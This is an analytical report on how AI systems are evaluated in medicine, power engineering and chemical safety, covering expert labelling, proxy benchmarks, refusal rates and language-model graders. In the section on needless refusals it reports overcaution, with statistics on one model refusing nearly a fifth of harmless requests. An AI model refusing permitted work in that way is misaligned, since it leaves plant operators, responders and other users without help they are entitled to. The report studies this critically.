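*Decide less, communicate more* received 117 proposals for its medical work. Over four weeks, it gave 19 candidates a sample task, interviewed seven and hired five. It was looking for general medical knowledge, which is more common than experience of a runaway chemical reaction or of restarting a grid after a blackout. Higher pay may attract more people with such experience, but it can't quickly increase the number who have it.

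Some institutions rely on volunteers. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tests AI models as research assistants, using evaluations and scores that researchers contributed voluntarily. This saves money, but volunteers select themselves, and people who are curious about AI may be more lenient or more demanding than their colleagues.

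#### Security clearance

Some practical experience with chemical weapons comes from government programmes whose details are classified. In the United States, experts may share them only with people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work. A chemist with this background might be able to tell an evaluator that a response is dangerous but not be allowed to say which step makes it so. The evaluator then can't ask an uncleared chemist for a second opinion, publish the answer key or send it to a commercial model for grading.

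Chemists without clearance can judge whether a reaction would work and whether a procedure is complete. They are less able to judge whether an AI's response solves a problem that has held up real weapons programmes, which matters more in rating how severe the response is. Cappello and colleagues noted in early 2025 that multiple-choice safety tests did not yet focus on high-consequence science such as chemical and nuclear risks, and described their work on such a test for chemistry.

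#### Confidential plant and patient data

A realistic outage case needs a map of the network, the ratings of its lines and the settings of its relays. The same information would help someone plan an attack, so utilities restrict access to it. Evaluators trying to save expert time can invent a network instead, but an engineer then has to spend more time checking that it behaves like a real one.

Medicine has established ways to remove identifying details, though they also take work. NOHARM's physicians rewrote each case by hand, changing ages, laboratory values and parts of the medical history that did not affect the advice. Shah and colleagues combined automated searches for identifying details with manual review. Both methods keep the clinical problem but may remove an unusual detail that made the original case hard. Wu and colleagues point out that privacy rules also keep AI companies from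 accessing real patient records, and they call for government support for benchmarks built on them.

#### Who pays the experts

An expert who hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can choose experts who are likely to approve. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* has nine authors, four of whom work for Canvas Medical, which developed the system under test. The clinicians who compared the system's notes did not know which company's language model had produced each one. This protects the comparison between models, but the clinicians had no competing product to prefer because all the notes came from Canvas Medical's system.

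Mercor has a different conflict of interest because it sells training data to AI developers and also publishes an index that ranks their models in medicine, law and other fields. Mercor's own contractors write the index's tasks and rubrics. A developer that buys Mercor's data may score higher because its model was trained on similar tasks, and Mercor benefits if its customers' scores rise.

Academic teams have industry ties too. NOHARM discloses that several of its authors have consulted for Google or Google DeepMind, whose models are among those tested. But its physicians rated possible actions rather than the responses of named systems, so they could not easily have favoured one company. When experts do read responses, an evaluator can partly guard against bias by hiding the system's name and having someone other than the developer choose the panel.

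### Reusing the labels

Developers pay for good labels only once, which answers much of the complaint about cost. In Shah and colleagues' project, twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing rubrics, which comes to about $92,000 at $100 an hour. The benchmark uses 1,646 of these rubrics, at a cost of about $56 each. A model grader then applied them to 57,610 notes, ten for each of 823 cases from each of seven versions of the system. Having one clinician read each note for five minutes would have taken about 4,800 hours and cost $480,000, and the gap would grow with every further version.

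The rubrics become less useful as systems improve. The median score rose from about 84% for the first four versions to about 95% for the last three, and at least a quarter of the later scores were perfect. When so many notes already get full marks, the rubrics can't show whether the next version is better. They may also miss new kinds of error, because the clinicians wrote them after seeing notes from earlier versions.

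A more serious limit is that published test cases end up in training data. A model that has seen the cases and their answers can score well without being any safer. Wu and colleagues therefore published only 30% of NOHARM's cases. To test how seeing the cases would affect scores, they gave one model the public cases together with the experts' recommendations and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the benchmarked systems showed this gap.

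This is good evidence that the systems had not memorised the public cases, but the check works only while the private cases remain private. To test a commercial model, an evaluator has to send every case to the developer's servers. If the developer kept the cases and trained on them, scores on both sets would rise together, with no gap to reveal the memorisation. Wu and colleagues asked the companies behind the clinical tools to provide access without storing any data.

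Keeping cases private also makes their labels harder to check. Outside specialists found the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions, but they can't check the 70% of NOHARM's cases that remain private.

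## Exam questions, guidelines and other substitutes for expert labels

Evaluators who cannot afford new expert labels, or cannot show their cases to outside specialists, often use proxy labels instead. These include exam answer keys, government guidebook instructions for emergencies such as chlorine leaks, and counts of how often a system refuses requests. Proxy labels cost little per response, so evaluators can apply them to every new model as soon as it comes out.

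A proxy for expert judgement works as long as it rises and falls with that judgement. Exam scores might track engineers' opinions of early language models quite well, because a model with little engineering knowledge would get low marks from both. But the exam may also reward something the engineers don't care about, such as recognising the right answer in a list. Even a good proxy can stop working as models improve. Once every model can answer textbook questions, exam scores bunch together near the top, and the remaining differences in the quality of their advice come from skills the exam doesn't test. This happens sooner if developers train their models on similar questions.

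### EPRI's exam for the power industry

The American Public Power Association reported in December 2025 that EPRI's 94 experts had written more than 2,100 questions with answers, using public sources such as the institute's own reports. Models first answered multiple-choice questions without web search and then with it. For the last phase, EPRI (2026) rewrote some of the questions as open-ended ones, which is closer to how an engineer would ask them.

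Leading models scored 83% to 86% on multiple choice. Accuracy averaged 27 percentage points lower on open-ended questions, and top models scored only 46% to 71% on the expert-level ones. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports a lower top score on the hardest open-ended questions, 63% for GPT-5, with the other models between 46% and 59%. The difference may depend on whether the models could search the web.

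Slides from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) break the results down by model. These scores give hard questions extra weight and differ slightly from the published range.

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Multiple choice with web search (%) | Open-ended with web search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87 | 88 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 88 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 88 | 63 |
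| Grok 4 | 88 | 88 | 52 |

With web search, all four models got the same multiple-choice score, but their open-ended scores differed by up to 15 points. Without search, Grok 4 scored highest on multiple choice but lowest on open-ended questions, so a utility that chose an assistant by its multiple-choice score would have picked the one with the worst open-ended answers.

### What explains the 27 points

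Multiple choice rewards guessing. If a question has four options and a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, then

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4.

A score of 88% therefore implies that the model can answer 84% of the questions without guessing, or only 76% if it can always rule out two of the four options before it guesses. So guessing could account for 4 to 12 of the 27 points. These points make the multiple-choice score too high, because an engineer with a real question has no list of options to give the model.

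Marking errors could make the open-ended score too low, because a correct answer may be worded differently from the key. According to EPRI Journal, the marking was automated, with optional expert review for higher-stakes questions and edge cases. The four models averaged 61.5% on open-ended questions. If the automated marking rejected one in ten correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, the true figure would be about 68%, which would account for another 7 points. If it also accepted one in ten wrong answers, the true figure would be about 64%.

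Guessing and marking errors together could thus explain from 4 to 19 points. Some of the rest may come from the choice of questions. Only a subset of the questions went into the open-ended phase, although EPRI attributes the gap to the open-ended format. If the 88% refers to the full set and the subset was harder, part of the gap is unrelated to the format. *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025) gives preliminary results in which average accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% across topics, so the mix of topics alone could shift a score by several points.

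The weighting may also widen the gap. EPRI counted each question for experienced engineers twice and each question for specialists three times. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, weighted one, two and three, and removing the answer options lowers scores by 10 points on the easy questions, 25 on the medium and 40 on the hard. The unweighted average drop is 25 points, but the weighted average drop is 30.

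Whatever remains is the effect that a utility cares about, which is that a model can recognise a correct statement about a relay but can't produce one. To measure it, an evaluator could give the models the same subset in both formats and have engineers mark 100 of the open-ended answers, which would take one engineer about eight hours at five minutes per answer. Having engineers sit both versions would also help. If they lose 20 points too, the open-ended questions are probably unclear or marked too strictly.

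EPRI adds new models to its live results page, *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, as it tests them. It still describes open-ended and expert-level questions as harder. But the percentages above are for models from 2025, so they don't show what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

EPRI Journal advises utilities to start with uses where errors are easy to spot and do little damage, such as drafting and summarising, and to have engineers review anything that affects safety. That advice is sensible however the 27 points divide up. Even a perfect score would not show that an assistant can handle a planned outage, because the questions come from published reports. The relay settings and last-minute changes that caused trouble in 2006 were not in any report beforehand.

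### Two readings of the same chemistry test

In chemistry, evaluators use proxies to avoid having a model help someone make a weapon, as well as to save money. WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 408 four-option multiple-choice questions. Specialists wrote them to cover knowledge related to misuse and left out anything too sensitive to publish.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported that all 18 models scored above the human expert baseline of 43.3%. Scores ranged from 53.2% for a small Llama model to 79.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers concluded that hazardous chemical knowledge could be readily accessible in current models, which would lower the barriers to misuse.

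Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), published with the company's first open-weight model, used the same 408 questions. Beam scored 62.4%, and the models in the comparison ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. All of them would have beaten the experts too, but the company compared Beam with other open-weight models rather than with the experts, and described Beam's capabilities on this test as limited. It also cautioned that higher accuracy alone does not demonstrate an operational ability to make chemical weapons.

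#### A baseline from two people

The 43.3% comes from two experts who worked without outside resources. The guessing formula implies that they knew only about 24% of the answers. That is plausible because the test covers many branches of chemistry, and a chemist who knows one branch well may know little about another. But two people are too few to show how widely experts vary, and a chemist with a real problem would look things up. A model that beats this baseline remembers more of the material than the two chemists did, but it does not necessarily offer more than a library would.

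The baseline nevertheless affects which models trigger a warning. Shanghai AI Lab gives each model a chemical safety score, the average of five numbers: the error rates on WMDP-Chem and two other knowledge tests, and the refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. A score below 51.3% counts as an early warning. The lab derived this threshold from the experts' 43.3% accuracy on WMDP-Chem, an assumed expert accuracy of 80% on the other two knowledge tests, and a minimum refusal rate of 80%.

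Based on the published figures, OpenAI's o4-mini scores 51.1%, just short of the threshold. If the two experts had averaged seven more correct answers out of 408, the threshold would have dropped to 51.0% and o4-mini would have passed. The researchers call the threshold a preliminary reference and recommend studying in more detail how an attack might happen before anyone relies on it.

#### Why the score cannot settle the matter

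A model that answers 78% of these questions would be alarming if a malicious group's main obstacle were knowledge, but it would matter much less if the main obstacles were getting materials and doing the practical work. The model would score 78% in either case, so the score can't show which is true. Chemists who know where such projects fail could help to settle this, as could studies of people working with and without AI. Shanghai AI Lab acknowledges that in earlier studies of this kind, models gave no significant advantage over the internet, even though GPT-4 could answer 60% to 75% of the WMDP questions.

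Reflection AI also concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge remains at the level of general, publicly available science. The test can't establish this because it leaves out sensitive material, so the conclusion has to rest on the other evidence the company cites, including an outside evaluation. The company also had an interest in a reassuring result, since it was releasing the model.

A low score would be more informative, because a model that does no better than the 25% expected from guessing can probably give users little of this knowledge. Evaluators can therefore use the test to help decide which models need closer study, as Shanghai AI Lab proposes for automated tests in general.

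The test may be becoming less useful even for that purpose. The best score was 79.4% in July 2025 and 78.2% in November 2026, although models had improved greatly in between. Differences in procedure may explain some of this. The Shanghai researchers had models write out a reply, whereas Reflection AI compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the four answer letters, so the model could not reason before answering. Reflection AI also tested only open-weight models. The answer key may also contain errors. Until the cause of the plateau is known, nobody can use the two sets of scores to tell whether models have become more dangerous.

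### A guidebook as the answer key

Official guidelines are in one respect a stronger substitute for expert labels than exams, because experts wrote them for people who would act on them. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) bases its benchmark on the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, a 400-page manual that North American firefighters and other first responders consult when a hazardous chemical leaks or burns. For each chemical, the guidebook covers six topics, including fire, first aid, protective clothing and evacuation.

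The researchers named 100 chemicals in four ways each and asked models for advice on all six topics, for a total of 2,400 requests. A model grader compared each response with the guidebook and gave it 0, half a point or a full point. GPT-4o did best with 52.7%. The models are now old, but the benchmark is still a good example of using a guideline in place of expert labels.

#### What the guidebook captures

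The guidebook is useful for finding omissions in answers. In one example, GPT-4o gave detailed advice about a fire involving sodium superoxide, a powerful oxidiser. It named a suitable extinguisher, warned against water and proposed an evacuation distance. A non-expert would probably have given the answer full marks, but it got half a point because it did not mention that containers may explode when heated or that runoff may create a fire hazard.

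Comparing answers with the guidebook also shows when a number is missing. Where the guidebook gives a figure, such as an evacuation distance, the models gave a figure of the right kind in only 20% of cases. An answer like "Evacuate the surrounding area" seems sound but leaves out the distance police need to place roadblocks.

For responses that did contain a number, Surana and colleagues calculated the average relative error:

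error = |guidebook value − model's value| / guidebook value.

They call this a measure of cautiousness, but it can penalize high estimates more than low ones. Suppose the guidebook recommends evacuating people to 330 feet. A model that recommends 990 feet has an error of 2, while one that recommends no evacuation has an error of 1. An estimate that is too low can never have an error above 1, however dangerous it is. A responder would normally prefer the larger distance, so the measure would need a heavier penalty for low estimates.

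#### What a responder at the scene would add

The requests name the chemical and state what has happened. At a real incident, working that out is often the hard part. Surana and colleagues note that responders draw on placards, container labels, victims' symptoms and the surroundings, and that the guidebook does not spell out all the skills this takes. A firefighter would look at the wind, the size of the leak and whether there is a nursing home nearby. An experienced responder would doubt a truck's placard if it didn't match the smell or the symptoms, but grading against the guidebook can't give a model credit for doing so.

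Responders would probably also mark down long answers, since they may have only two minutes to decide where to park the fire engine. The researchers read 20 of GPT-4o's responses and found that it often went beyond the question, for example by adding advice on protective equipment when asked about fire hazards. The grader's instructions allowed extra information as long as it was accurate, so GPT-4o lost no marks for this.

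One of the researchers, an emergency medical technician with five years of field experience, checked a sample of responses from three models, apparently 96 from each. The technician agreed with the grader on 76% of GPT-4o's responses, 89% of Llama 3.1's and 95% of Phi-4's, but used the same guidebook pages as the grader. The agreement is therefore evidence that the grader applied the guidebook correctly, but not that the guidebook is a good measure of the quality of advice.

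The sample also looks different from the full set. The grader gave Phi-4 a score of 86.5% on the sample, but the model scored only 25.2% in the main results, and Surana and colleagues do not explain the difference. The other two models also scored 17 to 19 points higher on the sample. Either the sample was much easier or one of the tables contains a mistake, so the agreement figures may not apply to the main results.

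Exam scores would have been a poor substitute for the advice scores, whichever table is right. Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 both got 60% on a separate set of 865 multiple-choice questions from public quizzes on hazardous materials, but Phi-4's advice score was 25 points below Llama 3.1's in the main results and 17 points above it in the sample.

### Refusal rates

Refusals are the easiest labels to collect, because an evaluator only has to send a model harmful requests and count how many it refuses. The refusal rate depends heavily on the requests, as two sets of chemistry questions from Shanghai AI Lab show.

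| Model | Refused on HarmfulQA (%) | Refused on SOSBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.7 | 81.3 |
| o4-mini | 45.4 | 83.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 29.5 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.3 | 53.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash refuses three-quarters of the chemistry questions in SOSBench but almost none of those in HarmfulQA, so an evaluator's conclusion about its safety would depend on which benchmark they used. The researchers interpret the low refusal rates on HarmfulQA as a critical failure of safety training. That may be right, but any textbook may answer the questions, or the models may have replied with safety advice. A chemist would have to read the questions and a sample of the replies to find out.

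#### Needless refusals

A model can get a perfect score on both sets by refusing everything, so some newer tests also include harmless requests. BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Reflection AI reports that Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones.

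On the company's own broader safety test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. It therefore failed to answer 18.5% of harmless requests on this test, compared with 2.8% on the other. The two tests cover different subjects, and the people who wrote them had to decide which requests were harmful. In a specialised field, a domain expert needs to make that decision, since a question about a toxic gas may come from a poisoner or a firefighter.

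Even a modest rate of needless refusals blocks many requests, because most requests are harmless. If 10 of 10,000 requests to a chemistry assistant were harmful, and the assistant behaved as Beam did on the company's test, it would refuse about 9 of the harmful requests and about 1,850 of the harmless ones. The real number of needless refusals would probably be lower, since test authors tend to pick harmless requests that look suspicious. But a plant operator asking about a leak would send that kind of request.

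#### Harmful answers that are not refusals

Refusal rates also don't measure what an answer contains. Under BioTIER's rules, any reply that addresses the substance of a request counts as an answer, even if it is wrong or incomplete. A useless reply to a dangerous request therefore lowers a model's score as much as expert help would. Reflection AI acknowledges this limit and adds that a test with single messages does not show how well a model would resist repeated attempts.

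The same limitation matters more for legitimate requests. A model that tells a firefighter to evacuate the area but gives no distance has not refused, so a test of needless refusals would record a success. A simple count of refusals would treat the reply to the patient who was running out of alprazolam as safe. In both cases the harm comes from what the reply leaves out, and someone who knows the field has to identify what it should have included.

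### Checking a proxy against experts

A proxy is trustworthy if its labels match those of domain experts on a fresh sample from the intended use. For an assistant that advises on planned outages, the sample could be last month's outage requests, if nobody used them to design the proxy. Engineers would judge the assistant's responses without seeing the proxy's labels.

Overall agreement with experts is not enough to validate a proxy. Suppose engineers judge 200 responses and find 40 of them unsafe. The proxy passes 17 of the 40 unsafe responses and fails 7 of the 160 safe ones. It agrees with the engineers on 88% of the responses but misses more than 40% of the unsafe ones.

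| | Engineers: safe | Engineers: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy passes | 153 | 17 |
| Proxy fails | 7 | 23 |

The proxy agrees with the engineers on 88% of the responses, but it misses 17 of the 40 unsafe ones. One in ten of the responses it passes is unsafe, though with a sample this size the true figure could be from about 6% to 15%. A utility could still use such a proxy to discard bad assistants early, but not to decide which advice an engineer no longer needs to read.

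The sample should also come from the systems the evaluator wants to compare. Nearly any exam will rank a strong model above a very weak one, as experts would. EPRI's multiple-choice questions separated weaker models from leading ones, with scores from 76% to 86% on one slide, but they could not separate the four models a utility was most likely to consider when those models had web search. For the same reason, a check on last year's models may not hold for this year's, so the evaluator has to repeat it when a new generation arrives.

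Real requests are harder to get than exam questions. The emergency technician who checked the chemical advice judged the benchmark's requests, not calls from actual incidents. EPRI plans pilots in which member utilities build AI assistants into their daily work. The requests engineers type during those pilots would make a suitable fresh sample.

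## Language models as graders

Engineers could not read every answer from such pilots, so utilities would probably use a language model to grade most of them, as developers of free-text medical tests already do. The reliability of the scores depends on which mistakes the grader makes, as well as how many.

### From a response to a score

A model grader usually works through a rubric one criterion at a time. It receives the question, the response and a criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". Software then adds up the points. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, a test built from real cases in online medical communities, use the formula

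score = points for the criteria met / sum of all positive points,

and raise any negative score to zero. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the negative ones describe mistakes.

If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child, a rubric might give 8 points for asking the child's weight, 5 for saying when to seek emergency care and −10 for recommending an adult dose. A response that asks for the weight but also recommends an adult dose totals −2 points, which counts as zero. If the grader misses the adult dose, the same response scores 8 out of 13 possible points, or 62%.

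To check a grader, physicians mark a sample of the same responses against the same criteria. Because HealthBench's physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, a grader that always answers "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI therefore reported macro F1, which gives the rarer label equal weight. For each label,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For "not met", precision is the share of the grader's "not met" marks that physicians also gave, and recall is the share of the physicians' "not met" marks that the grader also gave. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A grader that always answers "met" gets about 0.44, and one that marks at random in the same proportions as the physicians gets 0.5.

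HealthBench's own grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians, which is less than halfway from random marking to a perfect match. But according to Borgohain and Mariathas, its agreement with physicians was in the same range as agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, so it did about as well as a second physician. *JHealthBench-L* found a slightly larger gap on 52 of HealthBench's cases, with its graders scoring about 0.67 against physicians and physicians scoring 0.73 against one another.

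### German and Polish exam answers

Exam questions have more definite answers than health conversations, so they should be easier to grade. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, five models answered 3,800 exam-style questions. Physicians and nine model graders then marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained.

The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 against the majority view of ten physicians. This was about as good as a typical physician on these questions, since testing each physician against the majority of the other nine gave 0.709. Pairs of physicians reached only 0.612 on average, but that comparison is less fair because a panel's majority is easier to agree with than a single physician. The weakest grader reached only 0.327. The researchers used small or fast models with as little reasoning as the settings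 allowed, so stronger graders may do better.

The graders differed more from the physicians in how often they abstained. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine graders abstained on at most 0.5% of all answers, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Evaluators know to ask another specialist when a physician abstains, but they get no such warning from a grader that always gives a verdict.

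*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 743 open-ended answers that medical experts had marked. Agreement between the grader and the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.649. The experts accepted 220 answers and the grader accepted 270.

These three figures imply that the grader and the experts disagreed on about 116 answers. The grader accepted about 83 that the experts had rejected, and rejected about 33 that they had accepted. The experts had rejected nearly a third of the answers the grader accepted.

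A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. Some answers addressed a different but reasonable reading of the question, so the experts were not always clearly right. Others contained the expected answer and an unnecessary, incorrect addition. The graders tended to check for overlap with the reference answer and often missed such additions, which a patient might act on.

The experts agreed with one another (kappa 0.92) far more than the grader agreed with them. But this figure comes from only 15 shared questions, and the researchers calculated it after removing one expert whose marks differed from the rest. The true gap in agreement is therefore probably smaller than it looks.

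### What a rubric adds

Yan and colleagues compared grading with and without a rubric. A small language model turned physicians' online replies into criteria, and GPT-4.1 used those criteria to grade the responses. On 50 cases, its scores correlated at 0.54 with two physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a model that gave an overall score without a rubric. That model tended to give high scores even to poor responses.

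With so few cases, the true correlation for the rubric could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7. The physicians also appear to have scored the responses with the same rubric. If so, the grader with the rubric matched the physicians better partly because it, unlike the other grader, answered the same questions they did. The result is therefore weak evidence that the rubric covers everything a physician would care about.

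Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested that coverage directly. They had another model insert a single medical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed reason not to use a drug, into each of a set of responses from OpenAI's o3. The grader then scored both versions with the original rubric. On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, the score often stayed the same, in one example despite a hundredfold overdose.

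Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the altered responses, with two reviewers for each response. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the inserted error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

Rubrics work best when a criterion covers the fact that is wrong. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics. On the hardest pairs, the share in which the correct answer scored higher, counting ties as half, fell from 79% to 66%, and ties rose from 4% to 39%. Adding criteria for known types of error improved detection, but someone has to anticipate the error, and the added criteria also flagged some of the original responses.

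As with the chemical guidebook, comparing the grader's marks with those of experts who use the same rubric would not reveal this problem. A physician might notice the overdose but would have nowhere on the form to record it. Adding a question such as "Is there anything dangerous here that the rubric does not cover?" would easily fix that.

### When equal agreement is not enough

Developers often argue that a grader can replace experts if it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. The argument has some force, since few evaluators would reject a second physician for disagreeing that often. But it holds only if the grader disagrees in the way a physician would, sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, and no more often on dangerous responses than on harmless ones.

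Data in *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) test the first assumption. To choose a grader for a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, Ren compared five models on 6,853 of HealthBench's physician-marked items. The table covers the items on which the physicians agreed. They marked 14.8% of these as not met. The last two columns are calculated from Ren's percentages.

| Grader | Agreement with physicians (%) | Physicians' "not met" marks it also gave (%) | Share it marks "not met" (%) | Macro F1 |
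|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7 | 44.6 | 9.8 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron 253B | 87.4 | 55.3 | 14.2 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6 | 67.9 | 23.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1 | 69.5 | 26.7 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 37.6 | 0.64 |

Llama 4 Maverick has the highest agreement but misses more than half of the failures. Macro F1 does not reveal this problem either, because it ranks the two most lenient models first. GPT-5 catches the most failures, but about two-thirds of its "not met" marks are false alarms. The measured failure rate for the same set of responses could therefore be 10% or 38%, depending on the grader. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b as the best balance, although it still misses almost a third of the failures.

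Nemotron's grades give an almost exactly correct overall failure rate, but only because its false alarms happen to balance its misses. An expert who read only the responses Nemotron marked as failures would see little more than half of the real failures.

Adding test cases does not remove a grader's consistent bias. A grader that is 10 points too lenient on 100 responses will still be about 10 points too lenient on 10,000. Graders are often too strict as well. All nine candidate graders for *JHealthBench-L* scored responses lower than physicians did. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 as a grader passed fewer criteria than a physician-aligned grader did for every model tested. Such bias, like an expert's strictness, matters most when a system has to reach a pass mark.

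#### Errors that cluster in severe cases

Agreement rates also count every mark equally, whether it concerns a polite closing or a fatal dose. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) instead tested six graders by planting 416 errors in the work of AI agents that use electronic health records. Only MedGemma, a model specialised in medicine, missed potentially dangerous overdoses. An average score would have shown that MedGemma was weaker than a general-purpose model, but not that it missed these overdoses.

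The graders' performance also depended on what information they were given. Graders given only the agent's final answer could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. They did much better with the full record of the agent's actions and what the health record system had returned. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result and made graders worse at noticing misreported clinical values, possibly because they accepted a plausible explanation instead of checking the number.

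Graders are also weak at detecting omissions. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), they could barely distinguish complete medical responses from incomplete ones. Clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all responses to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. Even when a grader and a clinician both called a response incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. Omissions made up more than 80% of NOHARM's severe errors, so a grader with this weakness would be least reliable on the most common kind of severe error.

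*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends testing graders on known errors of different severity. This takes fewer cases than measuring rare harms in a deployed system, because the evaluator can plant as many severe errors as needed. If a grader catches all 60 planted severe errors, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the grader misses fewer than about 5% of errors of that kind. Experts still have to judge whether the planted errors resemble real ones.

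### Shared blind spots

A language model may have learned the same falsehoods as the system it grades. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a GPT model may give high marks to GPT-written text that contains errors, because neither model recognises them.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A grader whose weaknesses are unrelated to the system's misses 10% of the errors, or 5. A second grader makes the same factual error that led to 30 of the wrong answers, so it misses all 30, plus 10% of the other 20, for a total of 32. If both graders accept every correct answer, their accuracy is 99.5% and 96.8%. Both figures are high, but the second grader misses more than six times as many errors. Testing the graders on answers from an unrelated system might not reveal this difference.

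The German study tested for favouritism by comparing each grader's marks with the marks that graders from other model families gave the same answers. Four of five models marked their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than the outside graders did. In five of six comparisons, models also marked answers from another model in their own family more favourably, by 4 to 12 points.

These figures may overstate favouritism. A grader that scores every model 10 points too high would also score itself 10 points too high, without favouring itself. Subtracting the excess it gives unrelated models would isolate any favouritism. If the difference is real favouritism, it could easily change a ranking, because only 9 points separated the two best answering models. When a grader and a tested model come from the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* sensibly also reports the model's rank under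 a second grader.

### Panels of several models

Like a panel of physicians, a panel of models can reduce the errors that its members make independently, but not those they share. The German researchers tried every panel of three, five or seven members that they could form from seven models. The best of these 57 panels reached a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Even this tiny gain was probably inflated, because they chose the panel on the same data they used to test it. The models apparently shared too many errors, or the weaker members cancelled out any benefit.

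Borgohain and Mariathas cite a more favourable result from MedHELM, a collection of medical tests. A panel of models agreed with clinicians with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.47, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. But they suggest that the panel was probably more consistent than the clinicians rather than better at judging.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, used a panel of five models without comparing its scores with those of experts. The models scored 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, including wrong information, threats to privacy and unnecessary cost. The researchers took the median score for each kind of harm and called an answer critical if any median reached 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 13.4% of the answers were critical.

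No physician labelled any of the answers, so nobody knows how many of the 13.4% were dangerous or how many dangerous answers the panel missed. The researchers acknowledge this and suspect that one of their examples is a false alarm. They also didn't measure how many answers were correct, although the exam questions come with answer keys. Checking whether the panel flagged wrong answers more often than right ones would have been an easy first test.

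The panel was not independent of the system either, because Ministral-14B wrote all the answers and was one of the five graders. On average, it gave the lowest harm scores, and its score equalled the median 70.6% of the time, more often than any other grader's.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa argue that the panel's members complement each other because each is sensitive to different harms, and that the median suppresses individual biases. These benefits conflict because the median can also suppress a concern that only one member raises. Nemotron, for example, gave privacy harms more than twice the panel's average score, but privacy led to only one critical verdict in the study. An outlier, like a lone dissenting expert, may be biased or may be the only one that noticed a problem, and the researchers can't tell which without expert labels.

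### When a model outscores physicians

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in 2026 together with ChatGPT for Clinicians. *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, in The Decoder, describes the chatbot as free for medical professionals in the US. The test has 525 cases from conversations between clinicians and models, and physicians wrote a separate rubric for each case. OpenAI also asked physicians to write responses, with unlimited time and internet access. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, in Becker's Physician Leadership, lists the scores.

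| Source of the responses | Score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (GPT-5.4) | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

About a third of the cases come from physicians' attempts to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest conversations. That selection should have disadvantaged the models, which makes their lead more impressive.

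One interpretation is that a single expert can no longer adequately check such a system. A physician who missed a recent guideline change could mark a correct response as wrong, and one who would have left out a necessary test may not notice when the system leaves it out too. Checking is often easier than writing, so a physician who would have written a worse response may still spot a wrong dose. Even so, the result makes it hard to defend an evaluation in which one physician decides every mark.

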